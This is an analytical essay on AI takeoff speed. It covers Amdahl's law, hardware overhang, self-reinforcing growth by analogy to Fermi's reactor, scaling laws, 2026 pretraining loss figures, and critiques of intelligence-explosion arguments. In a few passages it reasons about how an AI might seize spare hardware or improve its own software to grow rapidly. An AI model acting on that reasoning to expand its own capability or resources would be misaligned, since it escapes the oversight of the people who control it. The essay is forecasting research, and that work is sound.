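Suppose nine tenths of the time in a research project goes to thinking and the other tenth to waiting for physical experiments. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still need a tenth of its original time, so the speed-up can't exceed 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *u* of the work can't go faster and the rest goes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(*u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*).

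The table applies this to designs A and B after the company rents 100 times more hardware, assuming that greater capability just means faster thinking.

| Share of work that can't go faster | Speed-up with A | Speed-up with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 100 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 50 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

B is 25 times faster than A if all of the work can be sped up, but only three times faster if a tenth of it can't. So an architecture can have an excellent hardware response on a test of pure thinking and a poor one on research as a whole.

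Yudkowsky argues that the share is small in most fields. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that their thinking limits the work more than the equipment does. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute of their instruments' time. But the argument applies to researchers who think at human speed. A laboratory that uses its equipment eight hours a day can do three times as much by running it 24 hours a day, and after that the equipment becomes the limit.

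The share isn't fixed, because a more intelligent system might learn more from each experiment or need fewer experiments. This is a reason to care about intelligence as well as speed. Yudkowsky also expects people or AI systems to invest in faster instruments once instruments become the main obstacle, though he accepts that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm.

### Hardware overhang

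Capability that grows rapidly with hardware can jump suddenly only if plenty of hardware is available. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common forecast that human-level AI would arrive soon after cheap computers matched the brain. They concluded that the speed of takeoff depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle, a conclusion Sandberg (2010) summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*.

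If hardware is the last obstacle, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and progress will at first be about as fast as hardware growth. If software is the last obstacle, computers will keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they can immediately run the AI on far more hardware than it needs. AI then arrives late and takes off sharply. Sandberg wrote that it seems hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

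For example, suppose that the price of computing halves every two years and that the software arrives 20 years after the hardware becomes affordable. A project could then buy about 1,000 times the hardware it needs. That would make design B 1,000 times as capable, but design A only 8 times as capable. So even a large overhang does not produce a fast takeoff if the hardware response is low.

The history of chess suggests that "late but smooth" is possible. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chips to beat Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. Home computers had therefore been powerful enough for world-class chess for years, and the experimenter put the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress. Yet chess programs did not improve suddenly, because programmers found better software gradually.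 According to Thompson and colleagues, the programs gained an average of 38 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. An overhang leads to a sharp takeoff only if most of the missing software arrives at once.

*The Scaling Paradox* describes how that could happen. It suggests that the inefficiency of today's models may mean that better architectures exist, and cites the human mind as evidence. If someone found an architecture with much stronger returns to scale and ran it in existing data centres, AI might become far more capable in a single step. This is another existence argument based on the brain, but the brain is not evidence of strong returns to added hardware.

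*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* raises an objection also made in the reading group on Bostrom's book, that a promising AI project will already be using most of the hardware it can get. Its developers are unlikely to work for years on small computers and then scale up at the last moment. This is a serious problem for the idea that one laboratory could suddenly find spare chips. It matters less if the new method needs so little computing power that its inventors see no need for a large computer, as with Byrnes's brain-like AI. However, Greenblatt's reply about cruder versions on large clusters applies here too.

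A better answer to the objection is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. devrandom (2024) estimates in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies of it at once. A rough calculation gives a figure fairly close to this. Training on ten trillion words in 100 days means processing more than a million words a second. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per word, so the same chips could produce around 3.5 million words a second, enough for 350,000 copies writing ten words a second each. Developers can therefore be using all their hardware during training and still have a large overhang the day it ends. But they can use that overhang only to run more copies or to run them faster, since a larger model would need another training run.

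Yudkowsky instead answers the objection by arguing that if the first advanced AI needs a vast amount of hardware, its algorithms are probably poor, and improving them will bring a larger gain. Some people also call this potential gain an overhang, and a commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* defines the term that way. This gain is better kept separate from a hardware overhang, because spare chips are available immediately, while somebody still has to discover the better algorithms.

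OpenAI may have had a small, ordinary overhang in 2026. According to gw, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell because the company scaled up in several steps over five or six months, using computing power it already had. If so, OpenAI needed months to use its chips even though it already had a working method.

### One-off growth and growth that feeds itself

A system that takes over spare chips gets a one-off gain. It might become 100 times as capable and then stop improving. Growth continues only if the system uses its new capability to get more hardware or better software, which raises its capability again.

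Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain the difference. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. While *k* was below 1, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further. When *k* reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000 (14 doublings) in the 28 minutes before the team shut the reactor down.

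The reaction grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the gradual decay of fragments of the split atoms. For the "prompt" neutrons, which appear at once, *k* was only 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't grow without the late ones. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Raising *k* by about half a per cent would have turned a reaction that people could control by hand into one that killed them.

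Suppose that 1% more capability lets a system obtain *g*% more hardware, or software improvements worth as much. Multiplying *g* by the hardware response gives *k*. If *k* is 0.5, an initial 1% of extra hardware leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total never exceeds 2%. If *k* is above 1, each round is larger than the last. This requires a *g* above 1 for design B and above 3.3 for design A. So a design with a low hardware response could keep growing if *g* were high enough, and one with a high response could stall if *g* were too low. The returns parameter *r* sets a similar threshold for software progress on fixed hardware.

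How long each round takes matters as much as *k*. Rewriting software or renting existing chips is quick, like the prompt neutrons, while building chip factories or running slow experiments takes longer, like the delayed neutrons. Growth that depends on these slower steps can still accelerate, but over years. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer existing hardware to waiting for new factories. He uses the reactor only as a simple case of growth that feeds itself, and doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion should resemble one.

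He also sets out the opposing case, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", where performance grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. If an AI puts a million units of work into improving itself, it gains 6 units, using base-10 logarithms. If it adds those to the original million and tries again, it gains 6.000003, so growth has practically stopped after one round. In this case, millions of geniuses would achieve little more than a single genius.

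The five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied make the premise believable. But the conclusion also assumes that 6 units of improvement are worth only 6 units of work, which brings back the problem of measures. Suppose that each extra unit of performance takes ten times more hardware. If that unit also brings in enough money, or leads to good enough software, to provide more than ten times the hardware, growth sustains itself despite the logarithm. If it provides less, growth dies out. Thompson and colleagues expect growth to die out in many fields once computing stops getting cheaper, because the cost of each further improvement will keep multiplying. For AI, the outcome depends on how a system's value rises with its performance, which a curve of performance against hardware can't show.

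Fermi had calculated beforehand how many layers of uranium the reactor would need. Before the last rod adjustment, he announced that this time the neutron level would keep climbing. It had settled after every earlier adjustment, so anyone who had only watched the instruments would have expected it to settle again. Fermi could predict the climb because he understood neutrons and uranium, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody understood AI architectures nearly as well.

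## How to show that a given architecture would grow this way

Fermi's prediction concerned a particular reactor, but most arguments about AI takeoff aren't about a particular system. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) distinguishes general arguments from special ones. A general argument uses considerations that should hold whichever route leads to human-level AI, such as that a working system would attract a lot of investment. A special argument starts from a specific route. Loosemore and Goertzel, who were both trying to build human-level AI, note that researchers may find an intelligence explosion plausible just because they think they understand the technical work. They keep to general arguments because those are easier to make without controversy.

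Only a special argument can place a particular architecture in the fast region, because a general argument doesn't refer to any architecture. The special argument has to persuade people who don't share the designer's confidence, so it needs evidence they can check. In 1958 the US Navy told reporters it expected the perceptron, a very simple neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and reproduce itself. The designers of a new architecture may be just as enthusiastic.

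### Five requirements

A convincing special argument for rapid growth with hardware has to supply five things:

1. A measured curve of performance against hardware. Developers need to train or run the same architecture on several different amounts of hardware, with good settings for each. If the curve flattens within the tested range, or if the gains really came from changes to the design, the claim is in trouble.
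2. A link from the measure to useful ability. If scores keep rising while the amount of research a system can complete stays the same, the curve is measuring the wrong thing.
3. Grounds for extending the curve, since a takeoff would happen beyond the range that anyone has tested. The grounds might be a theory of why the curve has its shape, or a record of small runs correctly predicting larger ones. A bend that nobody predicted counts against the claim.
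4. No limit from data, memory or communication within that range. If developers run out of training data, or if chips spend more and more of their time waiting for each other, extra hardware will add little.
5. Hardware that developers can get quickly. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that if the first human-level AI needs a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds more with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. An architecture that needs chips nobody has made yet fails this requirement.

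All five requirements must hold over the same range of hardware. If developers have tested an architecture on 10 to 1,000 chips and the forecast is for about a million chips, the argument depends mostly on the third requirement.

### Go, chess and Hex

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is a famous case of fast machine learning. It began with only the rules of Go. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, a search program used both to look ahead, and the network learned from the games the system played against itself. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to none. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games, and it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version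 that beat Lee.

AlphaZero applied much the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate them.

These training times show how performance rose over time on a fixed amount of hardware, so they give little evidence of how twice as many chips would have performed. They also leave out the years of research DeepMind did on Go before it could start a three-day run.

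In 2016 DeepMind published a hardware curve for the original AlphaGo, with ratings for the same program on different machines: 2,890 with 8 graphics chips, 3,140 with 176 and 3,168 with 280. The hardware response (the percentage gain in the odds of winning from 1% more hardware) was a little under 0.5 over the first increase and about 0.35 over the second. At the second rate, AlphaGo would have needed more than a hundred trillion times as many chips to reach a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Zero, a new architecture that DeepMind announced in 2017, played at that level on one machine with four chips. The curve was a fair guide to how AlphaGo improved with hardware, but it could not be used to predict how well the new architecture would play.

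In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured a proper curve of playing strength against training computation for AlphaZero's method. Jones trained many programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 to play Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges. Once a program had begun to improve, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. That is a hardware response of 1.25, compared with about 0.6 for chess programs over six decades and 0.4 for Stockfish 8. By this measure, AlphaZero's method was in the fast region for Hex until play became perfect and the response fell to zero.

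Jones also found a reason to extend the curve, which is that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Each time the board grew by one row and one column, players needed about four times as much computation to do any better than random, and about seven times as much to play perfectly. Ten times more training computation also cut the computation needed per move by a factor of about 15 for the same level of play.

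So this architecture does well on nearly all the requirements, but only for board games. A computer can simulate a game perfectly, and this requires only computation, so more chips automatically provide more training data. The rules also determine who has won. Someone running a company has no perfect simulation to learn from and no fixed rules that determine whether they have succeeded.

Mathematics and programming are somewhere in between, since a computer can check the answers, and language models have improved a great deal at both. Success with exact rules therefore transfers further than many people would have guessed in 2017. AI research is harder to practise, because testing a new learning algorithm means training a model with it. A reliable test may need a lot of chips, which developers also want for their other work.

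### Scaling laws for language models

For language models, the measured curves began with a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* showed that loss (prediction error) fell by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in training computation, over a range of more than seven factors of ten. Such regularities are called scaling laws. The slope was shallow, a criticism made in the Forethought essay on scaling, but few technologies have such a regular curve over such a wide range.

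Kaplan and colleagues also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. The two predicted the early words of a passage about equally well. After about 100 words, the LSTM gained little from reading more while the transformer continued to improve, so the change of architecture affected the shape of the curve as well as its height.

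The 2020 results also show that a careful measurement can be misleading outside the range it covered. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more computing power should spend most of it on a larger model and relatively little on more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the error to the use of small models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a training setting that should have varied with size. The two approaches are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan's team tested. Their efficiency diverges at larger scales, though Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the loss from using the wrong one stays below a factor of ten across much of the range developers now use.

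Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison of architectures, training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and measuring how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of the largest 2017 models. They also built a "retro" transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017. It was less efficient than a modern transformer by about the same factor at every size.

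The transformer is therefore a real example of an architecture whose advantage grows with hardware. That advantage is relative to the LSTM, however. A transformer's own loss still falls slowly as computation increases, and its improvement looks explosive only in comparison with a worse architecture. Gundlach and colleagues stress that algorithmic progress can seem exponential against one baseline and nonexistent against another. Their largest transformer also had just 29 million parameters, while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, so their figures for large models depend on straight-line trends continuing far beyond the sizes they tested.

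An algorithm that works better with more hardware supports the case for a fast takeoff when a company suddenly gets more chips, but counts against a takeoff driven by software on fixed hardware, where the extra benefit never arrives. Tom Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* how such scale-dependent gains can inflate estimates of the returns parameter *r*, which forecasters often calculate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs.

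Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations, and in 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But suppose the company also trains a model with the new algorithms on only 10²⁵ operations, and the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it. The gain on fixed hardware is then only 2.5 times. With the same research inputs, this correction would lower *r* from 1.2 to about 0.9, which is below the threshold for acceleration.

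Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. He says he is guessing about what companies do privately, and asks them to publish the figures. Since current estimates of *r* are so close to 1, even a modest correction could matter.

### The 2026 loss figures

OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 are the best public record of a leading company's pretraining. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate their measure, log-perplexity. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the word or fragment that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score 0.

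According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These models assigned the correct next fragment a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50%.

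The figures don't directly show how the architecture responds to hardware, because OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. If the model with a loss of 0.76 used ten times GPT-4's computation, each 1% of extra computation lowered the loss by about 0.08%. If it used a hundred times as much, each 1% lowered the loss by about 0.04%, slightly less than the 0.05% that Kaplan's team found in 2020. Better algorithms and data probably account for part of the fall, in which case the response to hardware alone was weaker than these estimates.

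*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI barely increased its pretraining in those years, as gw believes, the unchanged loss is no evidence about how the architecture responds to more hardware. If OpenAI had increased pretraining a hundredfold without improving the loss, that would count heavily against the architecture.

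The measurement may also be flawed. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments, which can affect the score, and it isn't clear that OpenAI corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The post's author doubts that Ord is right but doesn't rule it out.

Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the figures, with the bend in February 2026, and left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. They found that loss fell seven times as fast after the bend as before it. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on the method of fitting. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change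 is less clear, perhaps because its loss had kept improving while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Extending such a short trend is risky. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. Neither line shows why the rate changed, and the faster rate is a reasonable basis for a forecast only if its cause will persist.

### From loss to ability

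A sevenfold acceleration should be obvious in what the models can do if loss measured everything that matters, but Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no bend at the corresponding time. METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning, and that benchmark scores can rise through this skill while loss stays almost the same. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill because a model does no reasoning before it predicts each fragment of the test text.

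Techkoll also reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic, as in OpenAI's o3, raised capability while loss hardly changed. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measures how close the link is in 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A model's loss before post-training and its release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores on Epoch AI's index. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The results were much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which eases the worry that OpenAI's code-only test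 makes recent models look better than they are because they trained on more code.

So loss is informative about ability, at least in these models, but the level of ability that corresponds to a given loss keeps changing. A curve of loss against hardware would understate how fast ability grows if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning continue to improve. It could also overstate the growth of some abilities. On WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning skill, Epoch AI found steady progress and no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on this test, and Epoch AI suggests developers haven't trained for such conditions.

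It is also hard to tell a single improvement from growth that will keep speeding up. The pseudonymous AI commentator nostalgebraist discusses an example in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and some people attributed this to AI agents helping with the research. But neither company's rate has doubled twice. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If that's right, the two speedups had the same cause, and neither is evidence of a feedback loop.

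### How far language models could scale

Data would eventually limit pretraining, but not immediately. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion fragments of text, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion usable fragments of public text, 20 times as much. If model size has to grow in proportion to data, computation grows with the square of the data, so developers could use 400 times as much computation before the text ran out. Repeating text, generating it with AI or relying more on reinforcement learning would postpone the limit. Communication between chips is another limit. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that, for a three-month run on the hardware of the time, moving data around would start to waste a lot of computing power above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or 1,000 times what GPT-4 took.

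New hardware arrives too slowly to contribute to a takeoff lasting weeks. Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra systems for 2027, but Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter who follows data-centre construction, expects companies to have only a fraction of their planned systems in 2028 and to install most of them in 2029. A language model that took off that quickly would have to run on chips that are already installed, most of which are in use.

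Language models satisfy the first requirement better than any other general-purpose architecture, but their loss curve is shallow. Whether they belong in the fast region depends on the second requirement. The slow fall in loss has come with startling gains in what the models can do, and no theory connects the two. Yudkowsky observes, in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. Someone could know exactly how low the loss will be next year and still not know what the model will be able to do. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether language models belong in the fast region.

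### A brain-like design that nobody has built

Nobody can measure how ability grows with hardware for an undiscovered architecture like the one Byrnes expects. If he is right that one gaming GPU could train such a system, his estimate gives one level of ability at one amount of hardware, but calculating a slope requires at least two such points.

Differences in brain size between people are the closest thing we have to a hardware curve for the human brain, but they tell us little about a system with a thousand times more neurons. In large studies, brain volume and intelligence test scores have a correlation of about 0.2, so differences in volume account for only about 4% of the variation in scores. The range is also narrow, since few adults have twice the brain volume of others. Larger brains may come with other advantages, such as better childhood nutrition, and intelligence scores, like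 Elo ratings, have no natural zero. Comparing different species covers a wider range, but their wiring differs too.

Prototypes would be better evidence. Someone might build a system that learns in a brain-like way, with a thousandth as many neurons as a human brain, and find that it steadily improves at some task as they add neurons. If several such systems all stopped improving at a small size, that would count against the idea, though Byrnes could answer that they lacked the essential piece.

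A good enough theory could also show that an architecture would grow this way. Just as Fermi calculated how his reactor would behave, a neuroscientist who could write down the cortex's learning rule might calculate how performance depends on the number of units. But anyone who could write the rule down precisely could also program it, and by Byrnes's estimates, a small team could then train the system within weeks.

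### What small tests could reveal in advance

Conclusive evidence about whether an undiscovered architecture grows fast may not exist until somebody builds it. If it does grow fast, there may be little time left to use that evidence. Anyone who acts sooner has to rely on general arguments.

The problem is less serious if cruder versions come first, as Greenblatt expects, because developers could then measure a curve while the systems were still weak. It is most serious if the method does almost nothing until its last component is added.

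Small tests could still help with a new architecture once it exists. A developer can train it at a series of sizes, each using ten times more computation than the last, and write down a prediction before each run. All the smaller runs together use about 11% as much computation as the full-scale run. If the results keep exceeding the predictions, the developer will know before the full-scale run that the architecture's capabilities are growing faster than expected.

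In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM was visible in models thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, which suggests that researchers with modest computers could have used such a series to see by 2018 that the two architectures had different slopes. The tests need to be on whole systems, however, because when Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from improvements they had tested one by one, the product was nearly three times the gain from using them all together.

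Testing at only one size misses the most important information, which is how a change's effect varies with model size. METR's *Notes* page lists an April 2026 analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest is a good record of who found which improvement, but the contestants all train a model of about 124 million parameters, so they may discard changes that would help much more in a larger one.

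Once a model exists, developers can also test it in only hours by giving it ten times more thinking time, or running ten times more copies, and counting how many research problems it solves. This measures how much extra hardware helps when used in the ways that matter most in a very fast takeoff, and it doesn't depend on loss.

Weak results at small scale are harder to interpret, as Jones's players show. Each of the six steps from a 3 × 3 board to a 9 × 9 board quadruples the computation a player needs to beat random play, for a total increase of about 4,000 times. Someone who tested only on the large board, with too little computation, would have seen no improvement and might have given up on a method that later learned to play perfectly. Jones avoided this mistake by shrinking the problem along with the computation. Developers could do the same by giving small systems easier research problems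 and checking whether the difficulty the systems can handle rises steadily with hardware.

None of this helps if developers skip the intermediate sizes. A team that moved a new architecture straight from a few chips to a full data centre would learn its slope only from the finished system. Byrnes thinks one training run could take such a system to superintelligence in about a week, so the team would have to get useful measurements from smaller runs beforehand, or from checks it had prepared to make during the run.

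## Arguments that no bottleneck would slow the growth

An architecture could pass every small-scale test and still not cause a fast takeoff, because something else might hold AI research back. In a 2011 essay, Loosemore and Goertzel try to rule this out with arguments that apply to any architecture. They respond to possible limits that Anders Sandberg had posted to an email list that January: economic growth, investment, experiments, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light.

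The essay's target is an AI with 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. No existing measure of intelligence reaches that far, so the essay mostly treats the target as a matter of research speed. At 1,000 times human level, one year could bring as much new science as people would otherwise produce in 1,000 years. The essay measures the time to reach that target from the point when an AI understands its own design well enough to work as an AI researcher.

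The essay gives no time limit for the growth. Even a climb that took a century would count as an explosion of sorts, because the world would be very different afterward. A reader could therefore accept everything in the essay and still expect a slow takeoff.

### The possible limits one by one

Money was the easiest limit to dismiss. Loosemore and Goertzel expected companies and governments to invest heavily in any AI that came near human level, much as the United States had funded the Apollo programme. They were right about this. AI research was short of money in 2011, but investors have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, before there was agreement that human-level AI exists.

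Experiments are a harder problem, because an AI that wants faster chips may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. The essay argues that a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from many tiny, quick experiments, and that nobody can tell in advance which experiments are unavoidably slow. That is reasonable, but the target speedup leaves very little room for slow experiments. By Amdahl's law, research can't go 100 times faster if more than 1% of the work can't be sped up, or 1,000 times faster if more than 0.1% can't.

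Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that an AI that finds its own software too complicated to improve could move to faster hardware instead. They think a thousandfold rise in clock speed would be enough for an intelligence explosion. But the clock speeds of ordinary processors had almost stopped rising by about 2005. Chipmakers have since got most of their gains by putting more processors side by side, which helps only if the software can divide up its work.

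If the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, and Loosemore and Goertzel accept that the intelligence explosion would start slowly. They suggest that the first doubling of intelligence might take five years on rare and expensive hardware, or two months on ordinary chips. They call this a fairly minor difference in the underlying process, but it is a 30-fold difference in speed, which is most of what someone forecasting takeoff speed wants to know.

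The last limits concern communication. AI systems working together would have so many separate problems to solve that they would rarely have to wait for each other. Bandwidth inside a single system could matter more. If its working memory needs a connection between every pair of components, ten times as many components need about a hundred times as many connections. The essay argues that the system could still think faster, even if it couldn't hold more in mind at once, because electronics are much faster than neurons.

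Each of these replies is plausible by itself, but they depend on one another. The essay's reply to the difficulty of software is faster hardware. Developing faster hardware takes experiments, and its reply to slow experiments is more intelligence, which again requires better software. The essay doesn't consider what happens if several limits each slow growth moderately. It warns near the start that the factors interact too much for any reliable conclusion, yet ends by saying that the explosion should not be "a subject of serious doubt".

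### Whether two limits at once would be a coincidence

Loosemore and Goertzel make two arguments from the premise that two separate limits are unlikely to be reached at the same point. They find it implausible that laboratories, which are short of good scientists today, are also already running experiments as fast as nature allows. They argue similarly about the brain, which is slow because it is made of cells. It would be strange, they say, if the speed of light prevented a silicon version from running much faster than neurons do.

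The premise works well for the speed of light. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light, and nothing in evolution would have brought the two speeds close together. At that speed, a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. A signal in optical fibre can cross a data centre 300 metres wide in a thousandth of that time.

It works badly for research, because managers deliberately spend money in a way that makes the limits bind at the same time. If a laboratory finds that another $1,000 of computing time would add more progress than another $1,000 of salaries, it will buy computing time until the last dollar spent on each adds about the same progress. From then on the laboratory is short of both because of how it spent its money, not by coincidence. Natural selection balances the energy used by the brain and the rest of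 the body in a similar way.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI use this reasoning to estimate how much AI research depends on computing power. They assume competitive markets, in which the share of a research budget spent on an input equals the percentage by which research output rises when that input increases by 1%. They estimate computing's share at 59% to 75%. If they are right, a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would soon run short of chips to test the researchers' ideas.

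Loosemore and Goertzel also observe that companies complain about the cost of research staff but never that nature is too slow. They infer that more scientists would find ways to speed up experiments. If the number of scientists doubled, some surely would. But the essay's argument requires a gain of a hundredfold or more, and adding more of an input can help at first yet stop helping long before the gain gets that large.

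### Replies from Bishop and Thorstad

A 2012 book reprinted Loosemore and Goertzel's essay with a reply by the futurist Peter Bishop, who first questioned the assumption that the AI would understand its own design. He argued that people might build a neural network as intelligent as themselves without knowing why it makes the judgements it does, and that the network might not know either. This objection has become weaker. Developers still can't explain most of what happens inside a language model, but they keep making better ones by changing the data, the training and the architecture. An AI system could do the same without understanding itself any better than its developers do.

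Bishop's doubts about speed have held up better. He points out that the essay never defines an explosive rate, and that there is only one historical case. By his count, humans took about 50,000 years to create another intelligence. He wonders whether arguing about the rate is futile, like asking how many angels can stand on the head of a pin. That goes too far, since parts of the rate can be measured.

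In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may reach human level and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He stresses that this growth would have to last a long time. A quantity that doubles every two years still takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

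Thorstad's main philosophical objection is to Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. Long-run growth depends heavily on whether the gains stay proportionate. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, the 74th will be more than 1,000 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

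As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their abilities was relatively small, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines, so the example concerns design skill rather than intelligence. The first computers also couldn't design anything, so the example doesn't include even one full cycle of machines designing better machines.

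These are good objections to Chalmers, but Thorstad's own case against rapid growth is less convincing. He relies heavily on evidence that ideas get harder to find, and his best example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years. The industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up that pace in 2014 as in 1971, which means that research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

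But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures, about seven for computing hardware in general and five for graphics chips, though it says both may be too high. If AI systems had been doing the research, and their number had grown in proportion to the transistors, effort would have risen much faster than the difficulty did. A field's research productivity can therefore fall steeply while its returns are still high enough for an explosion.

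Thorstad also writes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. His own example is milder, because if a tenth of an algorithm can't be sped up, the whole algorithm can still run up to ten times faster. That limit would rule out Loosemore and Goertzel's target but still allow ten years of research in one. He does show that advocates have to give positive reasons to expect sustained growth, and can't just point out that no obstacle is known.

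### When software progress speeds up

Forethought uses a numerical example to define "enough" precisely. In the example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers.

Suppose the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the next 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers has doubled. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and in this model an infinite number of doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but growth accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the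 one before.

The general version uses *S* for software efficiency and *E* for research effort:

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E*^λ / *S*^β

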